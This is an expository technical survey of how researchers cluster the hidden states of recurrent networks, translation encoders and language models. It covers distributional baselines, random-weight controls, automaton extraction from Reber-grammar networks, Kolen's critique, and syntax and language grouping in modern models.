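It is hard to tell by eye how much a cluster tree adds to simple counts. Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues (1998) made a numerical comparison in *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks*, using 106 sentences from a primary school reader. They replaced each word with one of ten labels (nine word classes and a sentence boundary), so the clusters can't count as a discovery of word classes. The comparison is interesting because it shows how much of the network's skill remains after clustering.

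Their network, with nine hidden units, predicted 69% of the next labels. A trigram model, a table of what follows each pair of labels, predicted 62%, and a table based on the three preceding labels predicted 72%. They then used k-means to cluster the 642 hidden states and turned the clusters into an automaton, a machine with one state per cluster and a rule for moving between states at each input. With 18 clusters, the automaton predicted 60%, and adding more clusters didn't help.

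The network did better than the trigram table, while the clusters taken from it did slightly worse. Some of the loss may come from building the automaton, because Schellhammer and colleagues kept only the most frequent move wherever the data allowed several. All the scores also come from the training sentences, which favours large tables. Still, even if the clusters seem no richer than simple counts, the network itself may have learned more.

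### Word classes with no network at all

Chater and Conkey proposed clustering the statistics of real language to see what to expect from a network trained on it. Redington, Chater and Finch (1998) did this on a large scale in *Distributional Information*. To study how children might acquire word classes, they used more than 2.5 million words of adult speech from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with and around children.

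They took the 1,000 most frequent words as targets. For each one, they counted how often each of the 150 most frequent words occurred in four positions: one and two words before the target, and one and two words after. This gave 600 counts per target. They compared the lists of counts by rank correlation, which uses only the order of the counts and so keeps a few very frequent pairs, such as *of the*, from dominating the comparison. They then grouped the targets into a tree using average-linkage clustering.

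They cut the tree at a level chosen by hand, which gave 37 clusters. The twelve largest held 910 of the 1,000 words. Many were easy to label, for example as nouns, adjectives or present participles. Within the nouns, words for food grouped together, as in Elman's network, and word order was again the only source of information.

To score the clusters, they gave each word the most common word class listed for it in a dictionary database. Accuracy is the share of word pairs in the same cluster that also belong to the same class. Completeness is the share of word pairs in the same class that are also in the same cluster. For a random baseline, they kept the cluster sizes and shuffled the words.

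| Class | Words | Accuracy (random) | Completeness (random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 407 | 0.90 (0.43) | 0.53 (0.14) |
| Verbs | 239 | 0.72 (0.25) | 0.24 (0.14) |
| Adjectives | 81 | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.45 (0.16) |
| Prepositions | 21 | 0.33 (0.03) | 0.53 (0.16) |
| Pronouns | 52 | 0.25 (0.06) | 0.24 (0.14) |
| Adverbs | 60 | 0.17 (0.07) | 0.18 (0.16) |
| All scored words | 956 | 0.72 (0.27) | 0.47 (0.17) |

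The class sizes and overall scores imply an adjusted Rand index of about 0.46. The running text gives 0.79 and 0.45 for what seem to be the same settings, which would barely change the index. Verbs have low completeness because they fell into three clusters. A higher cut raised their completeness to 0.69 and lowered their accuracy only to 0.66. The researchers could see the labels when they chose the cut, so they describe the results as an upper bound on the method's performance.

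Preceding words were more useful than following ones. With only the next word as context, accuracy was 0.42 and completeness 0.58, against random scores of 0.26 and 0.36. Chater and Conkey likewise got a better tree from the states just before a word, which suggests that the advantage wasn't peculiar to the toy grammar.

The method needs a lot of text. With 100,000 words, the clusters were barely better than chance, and it began to work well at about a million. It also needs to know how often words occur together, since most of the information disappeared when Redington and colleagues recorded only whether two words ever did. Because each word has a single list of counts, a word that is both a noun and a verb gets only one position in the tree, which is also a drawback of averaging hidden states by word.

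English word order alone is enough to recover much of the division into nouns and verbs, so a trained network whose activations cluster that way need not contain anything more abstract than a compressed table of which words occur near each other. Redington and colleagues add that the recurrent network doesn't produce the categories itself. The researcher's clustering program does much of the grouping, as it does with the counts.

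A network with such clusters has still learned something. If it starts from random weights and ends up with the statistics of following words, it acquired them through training, so knowledge of this kind can be both learned and inherited from the text. Counts are a useful baseline because they show how much of a cluster score requires a network, and only a score above theirs needs further explanation. They can't show whether the trained network's clusters existed before training.

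### Random weights as a control

Researchers can test whether the clusters are learned by running the same analysis on the same architecture with random weights. In a well-known early study, *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) used this control with probing classifiers. They compared LSTMs trained on several tasks with untrained LSTMs. (An LSTM is a recurrent network with extra units that regulate what it keeps from one step to the next.) They trained a classifier to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the hidden states.

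When the classifier was trained on all the labelled sentences, the untrained LSTM reached 93.7% and the best trained one reached 97.0%. Always guessing a word's most frequent tag gives 89.9%, so random weights apparently accounted for more than half of the improvement over that baseline. With 1% of the labelled sentences, the untrained network fell to 74.5%, below the 81.8% from guessing each word's most frequent tag, while the best trained network still reached 94.8%.

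Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifier was identifying the neighbouring words from the hidden state and memorising which combinations go with which tag, which takes many examples. To test this, they trained classifiers to name a nearby word from a single hidden state. The classifiers did better with hidden states from untrained LSTMs than with those from any of the trained ones. The hidden states in the toy model carried the same trace of previous words, but these networks are much larger.

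Earlier work on translation networks had found that the first layer was better than the second for part-of-speech tagging. Zhang and Bowman saw the same pattern in their control with random weights, so at least part of the difference comes from the architecture and not from the task the network was trained on.

Clustering uses no labels, so it can't memorise combinations in this way, which is an advantage over a large classifier. But it is still subject to Plate's problem, because averaging turns the trace of neighbouring words into a class difference even without labels. An analyst can't correct for this simply by subtracting the untrained network's score from the trained network's. Training reduced the information about which words were nearby, so the trained clusters may depend less on this trace than the untrained ones do, and two equal scores can have different causes.

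The control for Elman's network would be easy to run. It would use the same stream of words, averaging and linkage, and produce a tree from each of several sets of starting weights. Several sets are needed because, as the toy model shows, the result depends on how strongly the random weights carry the previous word forward.

In transformers, the architecture behind BERT and today's large language models, each layer updates a word's vector with information from other words in the text, rather than passing a hidden state from word to word. Transformers with random weights can still preserve similarities in the input, but recent results conflict on how much structure remains.

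*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to Pythia language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers often have a language model describe such a feature, then score how well the description identifies the text on which the feature is active. For 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder, the scores for trained and randomised transformers were far more similar to each other than to those of a control. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the transformer learned the feature.

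*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports the opposite result. It looks for meaningful features in individual dimensions of the activations, without training an autoencoder. In trained models from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, the average detection score was between 0.76 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. With random weights, it was between 0.60 and 0.68. An unsupervised search of the random models found one candidate in 600 attempts, a set of dimensions that responded to *widely*, *itched*, *installed*, *EqualTo* and *adding*, which have nothing obvious in common. The paper attributes the above-chance scores in the random models to similarities between input vectors that survive the random layers, much as the codes for words survive in the toy model. It used one set of random weights for each model.

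The results may disagree because the methods differ in how much the analysis itself can learn. A sparse autoencoder is trained on the activations, so it can pick up regularities of the text that a random transformer passes along. Reading single dimensions leaves less room for such learning. Clustering lies in between, since it fits no weights but still searches for groups, and averaging the activations by word can also bring out regularities of the text.

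## Networks trained on a known grammar

Researchers can more easily judge what training adds to the clusters if they know beforehand which clusters a correct network would need. Nobody knows this for natural language. Elman's templates fixed the word classes in advance, but his network could predict well without separating all of them. A finite-state grammar sets a stricter requirement. It consists of a few nodes joined by arrows labelled with letters, and any walk from the start node to the end node spells out a grammatical string. Two beginnings of a string are in the same state if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. Any device that recognises the grammar correctly must track the current state in some form.

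Servan-Schreiber and colleagues took their grammar from the psychologist Arthur Reber, who had used it to study how people learn artificial languages. The grammar has five letters and six nodes.

| Node | Legal next letters |
|---|---|
| 0 (start) | T leads to 1, P leads to 2 |
| 1 | S leads back to 1, X leads to 3 |
| 2 | T leads back to 2, V leads to 4 |
| 3 | X leads to 2, S leads to 5 |
| 4 | P leads to 3, V leads to 5 |
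| 5 | none, the string ends |

The string TSXXTVPS passes through nodes 1, 1, 3, 2, 2, 4, 3 and 5. Every letter occurs in two places in the grammar, with different successors. The first X in this string can be followed by X or S, and the second by T or V. So if hidden states group by node, the input code for the current letter can't explain the grouping. Nodes 1 and 3 are even harder to tell apart, because both allow S or X next and differ only in where those letters lead.

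### Three hidden units

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) give a fuller account of the experiment in *Graded State Machines*. They trained a simple recurrent network with three hidden units on 60,000 random strings of 3 to 30 letters. After each letter, the network had to predict the next one. Two letters were legal at each point and equally likely, so the best it could do was activate each at about 0.5.

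In the string TXXVV, the network responded differently to the two Xs. After the first X, its three hidden units were at 0.74, 0.00 and 0.93, and it predicted S (0.44) and X (0.37). After the second, they were at 0.06, 0.09 and 0.99, and it predicted T (0.50) and V (0.55). The input was the same both times, so the difference must have come from the copy of the previous hidden state. This partly answers the question of use without an intervention, because it shows that the network relies on its hidden state to tell the two Xs apart.

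The researchers used the network's next-letter predictions to test whether strings were grammatical. They counted a string as accepted if the activation for each actual next letter was above 0.3. The network accepted all 20,000 new grammatical strings. Of 130,000 randomly drawn strings, it accepted the 260 that were grammatical and rejected the rest.

The random strings are a weaker test than their number suggests. Only two of the six options (five letters and the end marker) are legal at the start, so two thirds of the strings fail at the first letter, and fewer than one in 240 should get past the fifth. The network's predictions on some very long strings with many repeated letters are better evidence. At every step, it predicted both legal letters and no others.

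The cluster tree, built from individual hidden states without averaging, grouped them by grammar node. The cluster for node 5, for instance, held states reached by V and states reached by S, which have nothing in common except that the string ends there. Within each cluster, the states divided further by the path the string had taken, so that endings in VV, PS and SXS formed separate subgroups, a distinction the grammar does not require.

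### The same tree before training

In their 1988 paper, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues clustered the hidden states at several points in training, using a reduced grammar and only 12 strings. They included a cluster tree from the untrained network, which the studies by Elman and by Chater and Conkey lacked.

Before training, each letter had its own cluster, subdivided by the letters before it. The distances were small because the starting weights were small. After 100 passes through the strings, letters with similar successors had moved together, and almost no trace of the preceding letters remained. The network gave nearly the same predictions for the first and second S in the grammar, which have different successors. By about 700 passes it distinguished the two, and the second S clustered with the second V. The string ends after either of these letters.

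In this network, training therefore produced the grouping by grammatical position, while the subdivision by path was there from the start. The researchers compared the trees by eye and for one small grammar, but the change is qualitative, so a numerical score is hardly needed. The middle stage also explains why path information seems to come and go. While the weights from the input are still changing, the code for each letter keeps shifting, so the copied hidden state is an unreliable signal and the network learns to ignore it. Once each letter has a stable code, the copy reliably identifies the previous letter, and the network can learn to use it.

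### When clusters follow the path

How closely the clusters matched the nodes depended on the size of the hidden layer. With 15 hidden units on the same task, only nodes 4 and 5 had a single cluster each. The activations for nodes 1, 2 and 3 split into clusters according to the arrow by which the string had reached the node. Node 4 could not have split this way, since only one arrow leads to it. The larger network could still serve as a perfect recogniser, and Servan-Schreiber and colleagues call the close match in the three-unit network "rather the exception than the rule". A network with three hidden units can represent little besides the current node, while one with 15 can represent the same node in several ways without making its predictions worse.

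Having too few hidden units can also cause errors. With some random starting weights, networks with three hidden units gave nodes 1 and 3 almost the same hidden state and then confused the first X with the second. Splitting a node over several clusters doesn't cause wrong predictions, though, so the number of clusters is a poor measure of how many states a network distinguishes correctly.

The path to a node can also help predict the next letter. In another experiment, the researchers trained a 15-unit network on 21 strings of at most eight letters. After TSSXXV the next letter can be P or V, but after TSSSXXV it must be V, because P would leave no room to finish within eight letters. The network gave P an activation of 0.54 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, although both strings are at node 4. The length limit means that node 4 is no longer a single state, since the legal continuations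 depend on how many letters came before. The clusters reflected predictions, letters and paths all at once. Clusters that look impure when scored against Reber's six nodes may therefore be correct for the language the network was trained on.

A last experiment poses more of a problem for clustering. The researchers put a simplified copy of the grammar between a first and a last letter that had to match, so that a string starting with T ended in T and one starting with P ended in P. A finite-state machine needs two full sets of states for the middle part, one for each opening letter. In the printed tree, however, hidden states at the same position in the middle part were closer together, whatever the opening letter, than states at different positions. The opening letter changed each state only slightly.

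That shading was enough for the network to predict the last letter correctly every time when the two middle parts had differed slightly in how often certain letters occurred during training, even on test strings without that difference. When the middle parts had been identical in training, the network was right 75% of the time. Cutting the tree into its most obvious clusters would have merged pairs of states that the task requires the network to keep apart. Small distances can matter a great deal, as they do for depth of embedding in Elman's 1991 network.

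### From clusters to an automaton

Researchers turned the clusters into an automaton to recover the transitions between hidden states, which Elman's cluster trees did not show. Jacobsson's 2005 review, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, describes the aim as finding a model, usually a finite-state machine, that mimics the network satisfactorily and is easier to understand.

Omlin and Giles (1996) give a step-by-step procedure in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their networks read a string of 0s and 1s and classify it as inside or outside a language. The hidden layer has $N$ units with activations between 0 and 1.

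1. Partition the states. Divide the range of each unit into $q$ equal intervals, which cuts the space into $q^N$ boxes. This is a cruder way of grouping than k-means, but Omlin and Giles note that a clustering algorithm could take its place.
2. Record the transitions. Start from the network's initial hidden state, feed in a 0 and then, separately, a 1, and note which box each leads to. Do the same from every new box, using the first hidden state that reached it to stand for the whole box. Stop when no new boxes turn up. A box counts as accepting if the output unit is above 0.5.
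3. Minimise. Merge any states that no further input could tell apart. A standard algorithm does this and always yields the same smallest automaton for a given language.
4. Test the automaton on new strings.

In the worked example, a network with two hidden units and $q = 3$ has nine boxes, and the search reaches six of them. The language consists of all strings without three 0s in a row. Four states are enough for it, one for strings that already contain three 0s in a row and one each for other strings that end in no 0s, exactly one 0, or exactly two.

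For a larger test, Omlin and Giles generated a random ten-state automaton and trained 25 networks with eight hidden units on each of five sets of its strings. They extracted automata with $q$ from 2 to 10. Different values of $q$ often gave different automata from the same network, and several of these classified the training strings without error. Omlin and Giles proposed choosing the smallest of those. The table gives average error rates on random strings of length 1,000.

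| Training strings | Network | Smallest error-free automaton | Other error-free automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

With enough training data, the smallest automaton classifies strings much more accurately than the network it came from. This is useful for learning the grammar, but it makes the automaton a less faithful description of the network. In the first row, the two must classify at least 4.5% of the strings differently, because the network's state drifts on long strings and the automaton's can't. Choosing the smallest automaton also relies on the training labels, so it favours the automaton closest to the grammar over the one closest to the network.

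### Kolen's objection

Two years before that paper was published, Kolen had criticized the whole practice of extracting automata from clusters in *Fool's Gold*. He starts from the textbook definition of a state, under which two situations are the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Two activations can be close together in the hidden layer without meeting that condition.

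One of his examples needs only a single number $x$, updated by the rule

$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1 - x_t)$$

with output A when $x$ is below 0.5 and B when it is above. Starting from 0.30, the values run 0.30, 0.84, 0.54, and the outputs are A, B, B. Starting from 0.31, they run 0.31, 0.86, 0.49, and the outputs are A, B, A. A cluster that contains both starting points therefore has no single future. Smaller clusters only postpone the split, because nearby values keep moving apart. Kolen shows the same behaviour in a network with three recurrent units. He starts it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01, and by the seventeenth step some of them give A and others B. An automaton extracted from such a system looks as if it makes random choices, although the system is entirely deterministic.

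His second argument is that a system's apparent complexity depends on how the observer divides its states into regions. His example is a dot on a turning wheel, observed at regular intervals. If the observer records only whether the dot is on the right or the left, each turn gives a run of *r*s followed by a run of *l*s, and the two runs differ in length by at most one. Across wheels of all speeds, these runs form a context-free language, which no finite-state machine can recognise because it would have to count without limit. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the same wheels produce a context-sensitive language, which belongs to a more complex class.

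The wheel argument is weaker against a single trained network than it sounds, because Kolen gets his languages by pooling wheels of every speed. With two regions, any one wheel produces at most three kinds of run. The argument from diverging states is more serious, but how far it applies has to be checked for each network. In the simple recurrent networks of Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, states tended to converge. With small random weights and the same letter repeated, a network with three hidden units settled into a fixed state after about three steps, and one with 15 units after about eight. Omlin and Giles's networks made errors on long strings, which is closer to what Kolen feared.

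Kolen disputed the claim that the extracted automaton explains the network. He had no objection to extraction as engineering, where one discards the network once the automaton is finished.

### Judging the automaton by behaviour

One reply is to use the network's behaviour to determine how finely to divide its states. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) does this with L\*, an older algorithm that learns an automaton by querying a teacher, in this case the trained network. Some of the queries are whether particular strings belong to the language, which can be answered by running the network on them. L\* assigns two prefixes to different states only when some continuation makes the network classify the resulting strings differently, which is in effect Kolen's own definition.

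L\* also has to check whether its finished automaton matches the network, and nobody knows a practical way to do that exactly. Weiss and colleagues approximate the check with a partition of the hidden states that starts as a single region. They compare the automaton built from this partition with the one from L\*. If the two classify a string differently, they run the string through the network to see which is wrong. If the L\* automaton is wrong, they return the string to L\* as a counterexample. If the partition's automaton is wrong, they split one region and compare again. The analyst no longer has to guess the right number of clusters, but still has to set how finely the first split divides the space.

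The method recovered the correct automaton for each of the seven Tomita grammars, a common benchmark of small languages, in under two seconds. For networks trained on random ten-state automata, the extracted automata agreed with the network on at least 99.9% of strings of length 1,000. On the same networks, Omlin and Giles's boxes often produced more than 60,000 states without finishing in 1,000 seconds, even with $q = 2$.

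Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognise balanced parentheses and extracted automata that handled nesting up to depth 8. When they used k-means instead, with up to 100 clusters, they got only a rough approximation to depth 3, which also accepted some unbalanced strings. Similarly, Schellhammer and colleagues' k-means automaton predicted worse than the network it was extracted from.

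The counterexamples also revealed errors that random testing had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds the method found that it wrongly accepted *25.net* and *5x.nem*. Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds. A network with a perfect score on random strings, such as the Reber network, may therefore still make simple mistakes on strings that were not tested. However, the method couldn't describe the email network, and proposed a 134-state automaton whose accuracy was close to chance.

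Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, apply a technique from the study of grammar learning that starts with a large automaton and merges states that seem equivalent, much as hierarchical clustering merges vectors. They extracted faithful automata for all the Tomita grammars, and using more data during extraction improved the results. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, extracted finite-state machines from a network trained on a language prediction task, with an algorithm that does not use the network's layout or weights.

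Judging the automaton by its behaviour answers the complaint that the analyst's choice of regions decides the result, but it does not guarantee that the automaton and the network agree on every string, or establish whether the network works like a finite-state machine inside. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, accept that a recurrent network can reliably hold an automaton's states as regions of its hidden space. They also show that such networks can use the movement of the hidden state to learn to predict context-free and context-sensitive languages, which no finite automaton can process. A finite automaton can describe a network of that kind correctly only up to some depth, and it will always fail on some longer string.

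## Sentence types in multitask encoders

With Reber's grammar, researchers could compare a network's clusters with a list of correct states. English has no such list, but researchers can write sentences that follow a few fixed patterns and check whether the activation vectors group by pattern. In *Natural Language Multitasking*, Brunner, Wang and colleagues (2018) did this with networks that compress each sentence into one vector, and compared networks trained on different tasks.

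### One encoder, several decoders

The encoder is an LSTM that reads an English sentence one character at a time. After the last character, another layer turns the encoder's final state into a vector of 256 or 1,024 numbers. Separate LSTMs, the decoders, receive only this vector. One copies the English sentence, two translate it into German and French, and a fourth outputs a part-of-speech tag for each word. The researchers expected an encoder with several decoders to produce vectors that are more informative about language, because each vector has to work for all the decoders.

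They trained networks with different sets of decoders on 1.5 million sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, which are available in aligned translations. The part-of-speech tags came from a standard software toolkit. Every network had the copying decoder, and copying was close to perfect. All the vectors therefore contained nearly everything about the sentence, including its syntax, so clustering could only show how prominent the syntax was.

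### The test and its results

Brunner and colleagues wrote 13 templates, such as "The [noun] is [adjective]", and filled each one 100 times with common English words. Blank input made a fourteenth category. They ran k-means on the vectors with $K = 14$, labelled each cluster with its most common category, and counted items from any other category as errors. If there were 100 blank inputs, the total is 1,400 items and purity is $1 - \text{errors}/1400$.

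| Decoders | Errors | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 51 | 0.964 |
| Copying, French | 26 | 0.981 |
| Copying, French, German | 24 | 0.983 |
| Copying, German | 22 | 0.984 |
| Copying, tagging | 8 | 0.994 |
| Copying, German, tagging | 0 | 1.000 |

In Brunner and colleagues' experiments, how well sentences cluster by syntax seems to depend more on the kind of task a network's decoders perform than on the number of tasks. One tagging decoder did much better than two translation decoders, and a German decoder alone did slightly better than German and French decoders together. These results don't quite support their conclusion that sentences cluster better by syntax the more decoders a network has.

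The network trained only to copy characters also scored very well. A template that is not the most common in any cluster adds 100 errors, so a total below 100 means that each of the 14 templates has exactly one cluster. This network already separated all of them, with about 4% of the items in the wrong cluster. Training on translation and tagging reduced these errors.

Each extra decoder also adds training data, because the network gets another target for every sentence. To control for this, the researchers trained some networks on half or a third of the sentences.

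| Decoders and vector size | Errors, all sentences | Errors, fewer sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, German (1,024) | 22 | 37 (half) |
| Copying, German (256) | 29 | 33 (half) |
| Copying, French, German (1,024) | 24 | 19 (a third) |
| Copying, German, tagging (256) | 3 | 1 (a third) |

They saw no clear trend. Two of the networks did better with less data, and the best network made 3 errors here but 0 in the main results, which they don't explain. So differences of a few errors, including the one between French and German, are probably noise. The gain from translation is less certain than it first appears, since the German network trained on half the sentences made 37 errors, compared with 51 for copying alone.

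The effect of tagging is much clearer. With a vector of 256 numbers and a German decoder, the network made 29 errors without tagging and 3 with it. But the tagging decoder learned from part-of-speech labels, and the sequence of tags almost defines a template. The researchers found this result unsurprising. It shows that supervised training can make syntax prominent in a vector, whereas Elman's network separated nouns and verbs without any labels.

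### What else separates the templates

The templates differ in length and fixed words as well as in syntax. Grouping them by number of words shows how well length alone predicts sentence type.

| Words | Templates of that length | A fixed word that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The [noun] [verb]; Are [nouns] [adjective]? | *Are* |
| 4 | The [noun] is [adjective]; The [noun] [verb] [adverb]; No [noun] ever [verb] | *is*, *No* |
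| 5 | The [noun] has a [noun]; The [noun] [verb] a [noun] | *has* |
| 16 | Two long templates | *In* at the start |
| 0, 6, 9, 11, 17 | One each | None needed |

Word count alone gives nine groups and a purity of 9/14, or 0.64. A rule based on word count and the five words in the last column would sort almost every sentence correctly without any information about nouns or verbs, so a perfect score doesn't require syntax.

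The two five-word templates have the same syntax (article, noun, verb, article, noun) and differ only in whether the verb is *has*. Putting them in one cluster would be grammatically correct but would count as 100 errors. They were the only templates that lay close together in the paper's plot of the best network's vectors, which was made with t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional points on a page that is designed to keep near neighbours together. The tagging network may have represented syntax better than its score indicates.

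The translation decoders could have lowered the error count by making length more prominent. Mareček, Celikkanat and colleagues (2020), in *Are Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Better at Capturing Linguistic Features?*, give some reason to suspect this. They trained networks to translate the same English sentences into one to five languages, then trained probing classifiers on the sentence vectors. In a network with a fixed-size vector between encoder and decoders, like Brunner's, accuracy generally rose with the number of target languages on eight of ten tasks, including sentence length. In a Transformer, accuracy improved at all consistently only for length and tense, and the direct tests for syntax trees were inconclusive. Mareček and colleagues suggest that the Transformer had enough capacity to treat each language separately, while the smaller vector forced the other network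 to find what the languages share.

*Encodings of Source Syntax* (Chang and Rafferty, 2020) found that translation encoders learn similar English syntax whichever of six languages they translate into, and that they learn it from explicit grammatical cues in the sentence. This fits the small difference between French and German. It also means that such encoders may rely heavily on fixed words and endings.

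The clustering procedure also favoured a good result. Brunner and colleagues set $K$ to 14, the true number of categories. They then ran k-means 100 times and used the labels to pick the run with the lowest error, which is the one they reported. They could have picked a run without labels by taking the one with the lowest sum of squares.

This choice could matter a lot. If k-means starts from 14 random items, the chance that they come from 14 different groups of equal size is about $14!/14^{14}$, or 1 in 127,000. The algorithm can recover from a bad start, and there are better ways to choose the starting points. But a run that ends with two templates in one cluster makes about 100 extra errors, which is more than the difference between any two networks. The average over the 100 runs would have been more informative than the best one.

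### Adding and subtracting sentences

The researchers also changed the vectors and looked at the output, which comes closer to testing whether the network uses the information in them. They took the vector for "I am one", subtracted the vector for "I am two", added the vector for "You are two", and gave the result to the copying decoder. If the difference between two vectors represents swapping one word for another, the output should be "You are one".

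The network with the German and tagging decoders produced exactly that. It also produced "A word is green", the expected result of the arithmetic. Brunner and colleagues count a third success, although the output was "Another attempts work" instead of "Another attempt works". The other two attempts failed. One produced "A need aid not!" instead of something like "An end is next!", and the other began correctly with "A large" but did not continue correctly. The network with a German decoder but no tagging decoder failed all five attempts.

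The researchers say they didn't pick the examples, but that five are too few to be representative. The three successes all swap words with the same number of letters (*one* and *two*, *works* and *fails*, *word* and *tree*), which may be easier for a network that reads and writes characters than replacing *start* with *end*. The two networks also differed in vector size, 256 versus 1,024, so tagging may not explain the better result. All five examples replace one word with another, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence about sentence types. A more direct test would use the difference between two templates to turn a statement into a question.

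### Separating syntax from length and wording

A better test would use the same words in different structures. *The cat that saw the dog slept* and *The cat that the dog saw slept* contain the same seven words, but the cat sees the dog in the first and the dog sees the cat in the second. If many sets of words are each used in both structures, neither length nor vocabulary can separate the two types. The researcher can then score how well the clusters match structure and how well they match wording. Running the same test on an untrained encoder and on plain word counts would show how much of either score is possible without learning.

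Psychologists have used this kind of design with people. *Neural reality of argument structure constructions* (Li et al., 2022) describes a study in which Bencini and Goldberg (2000) combined four verbs with four sentence constructions and asked people to sort the sentences by meaning. Sorting by verb or by construction would give four piles, so the number of piles doesn't favour either. On average, people's piles were closer to a sort by construction. In a similar German experiment with 40 participants, people mostly sorted by verb. Those participants knew German grammar, so a network whose vectors cluster by wording may still represent structure.

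Li and colleagues adapted the task for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, replacing the piles with hierarchical clustering of sentence vectors. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023), a review, points out that the test sentences had no words in common, so shared vocabulary couldn't explain any grouping by construction.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to Brunner's experiment, and it controls wording much better. It used 2,098 sentences built on 96 part-of-speech templates and gave each one a "syntax twin", a sentence with the same tags but an unrelated meaning. For example, *The weary traveler stopped at an inn* is paired with *A clever fox hid behind a bush*. The average word overlap between twins was only 0.1. The main model was DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters).

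Instead of clustering, they averaged the vectors of all sentences with the same template, which gives a syntax centroid $S$. They then removed from each sentence vector $X$ the part that lies along this centroid:

$$X' = X - \frac{X \cdot S}{\lVert S \rVert^2}\, S$$

The centroids came from different sentences than the ones they were removed from. A linear classifier trained on the twins identified the template of the original sentences with 85% accuracy. Removing the centroid of a sentence's own template lowered accuracy to 10%, while removing that of a randomly chosen other template lowered it only to 81%. Removing a centroid for the sentence's meaning, averaged over translations into six languages, left accuracy at 85%. In two smaller models, removing the correct syntax centroid lowered accuracy to about 1%, roughly chance.

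The templates still vary from six to ten words, but five lengths can't distinguish 96 templates, so length explains little of the 85%. Vocabulary can't explain much of it either, because the sentences have few words in common. This is far better evidence of grammatical grouping than the error counts from 2018. However, "syntax" here means a sequence of word classes, and Acevedo and colleagues note that two sentences can have the same sequence but different structures. The method doesn't compare pairs such as *She opened the box with a key*, where the last three words describe the opening, and *She opened the box with a lid*, where they describe the box.

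To see whether training produces the grouping, they looked at Pythia, a model with published checkpoints from before and during training. The syntax centroids accounted for up to about half of the vectors' squared length very early in training, while the share for meaning grew later. They didn't repeat the template classifier on the untrained model. They also didn't test how removing a centroid affects the text the model writes, so their results don't show whether the model uses this information.

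### Meaning, language or language family

In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson and colleagues (2016) found that a network trained on many languages placed sentences near their translations rather than near other sentences in the same language. They took 74 sentences in English, Japanese and Korean, had one network translate each version into the other two languages, and recorded a vector at every step of the output. In a t-SNE plot of the 9,978 vectors, translations of the same sentence formed a cluster whatever the languages were.

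They judged this by eye. Different sentences also vary in topic, names and numbers. The cluster they show in detail is about the height of the stratosphere and includes the figures 10km and 50km, which may look the same in all three languages.

Another of their networks grouped sentences by meaning less neatly. The researchers trained it to translate Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, then tested it on translating directly from Portuguese to Spanish, which it had not been trained to do. Many of these translations formed a large separate region in the plot. The further a translation was from its counterpart in a trained language pair, the lower its quality tended to be (a correlation of −0.42). The correlation is only moderate, and difficult sentences could cause both the distance and the lower quality.

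Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, found that languages group by family, such as Slavic or Turkic. Their network translated between English and 102 other languages, and they ran the same 3,000 or so sentences through it in every language. Script affected the grouping most at the input and less in higher layers. Even at the input, Serbian and Croatian were each other's nearest neighbours, although in this data Serbian is written in Cyrillic and Croatian in the Roman alphabet. English sentences moved apart in the encoder depending on the language they were to be translated into.

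Kudugunta and colleagues clustered languages, representing each as a single point. They measured the similarity of two languages by finding the linear transformations that best align their sentence vectors, then averaging the resulting correlations. This measure ignores any constant shift between the two sets of vectors. If every French vector were the Spanish vector for the same sentence plus a fixed displacement, the two languages would count as identical, but k-means might separate their sentences perfectly.

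A simple model shows how sentences can group by meaning and by language at once. Suppose a sentence vector is the sum of a part for content, $m$, and a part for language, $l_a$. The centroid of language $a$ is then $c_a = \bar m + l_a$, where $\bar m$ is the average content. For a sentence $x$ in language $a$ and any other language $b$,

$$\lVert x - c_b \rVert^2 - \lVert x - c_a \rVert^2 = \lVert l_a - l_b \rVert^2 + 2\,(m - \bar m) \cdot (l_a - l_b)$$

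If differences in content are at right angles to differences in language, the last term is zero, and the sentence is closer to the centroid of its own language, however small the difference between the languages. But its nearest neighbour can still be its translation, for example when the squared distance is 1 between the two languages and 9 between two different contents.

In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) ran 400,000 parliamentary sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French through Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. In the first, middle and last layers, 98 to 99% of the sentences were nearest to the centroid of their own language. They conclude that language organises the vectors more than content does in all layers. However, the simple model gives the same result even when content differences are nine times larger than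 language differences, so the finding shows only that language can be detected throughout the model. Comparing each sentence's distance to its translation with its distance to other sentences in the same language would show whether language or content differences are larger.

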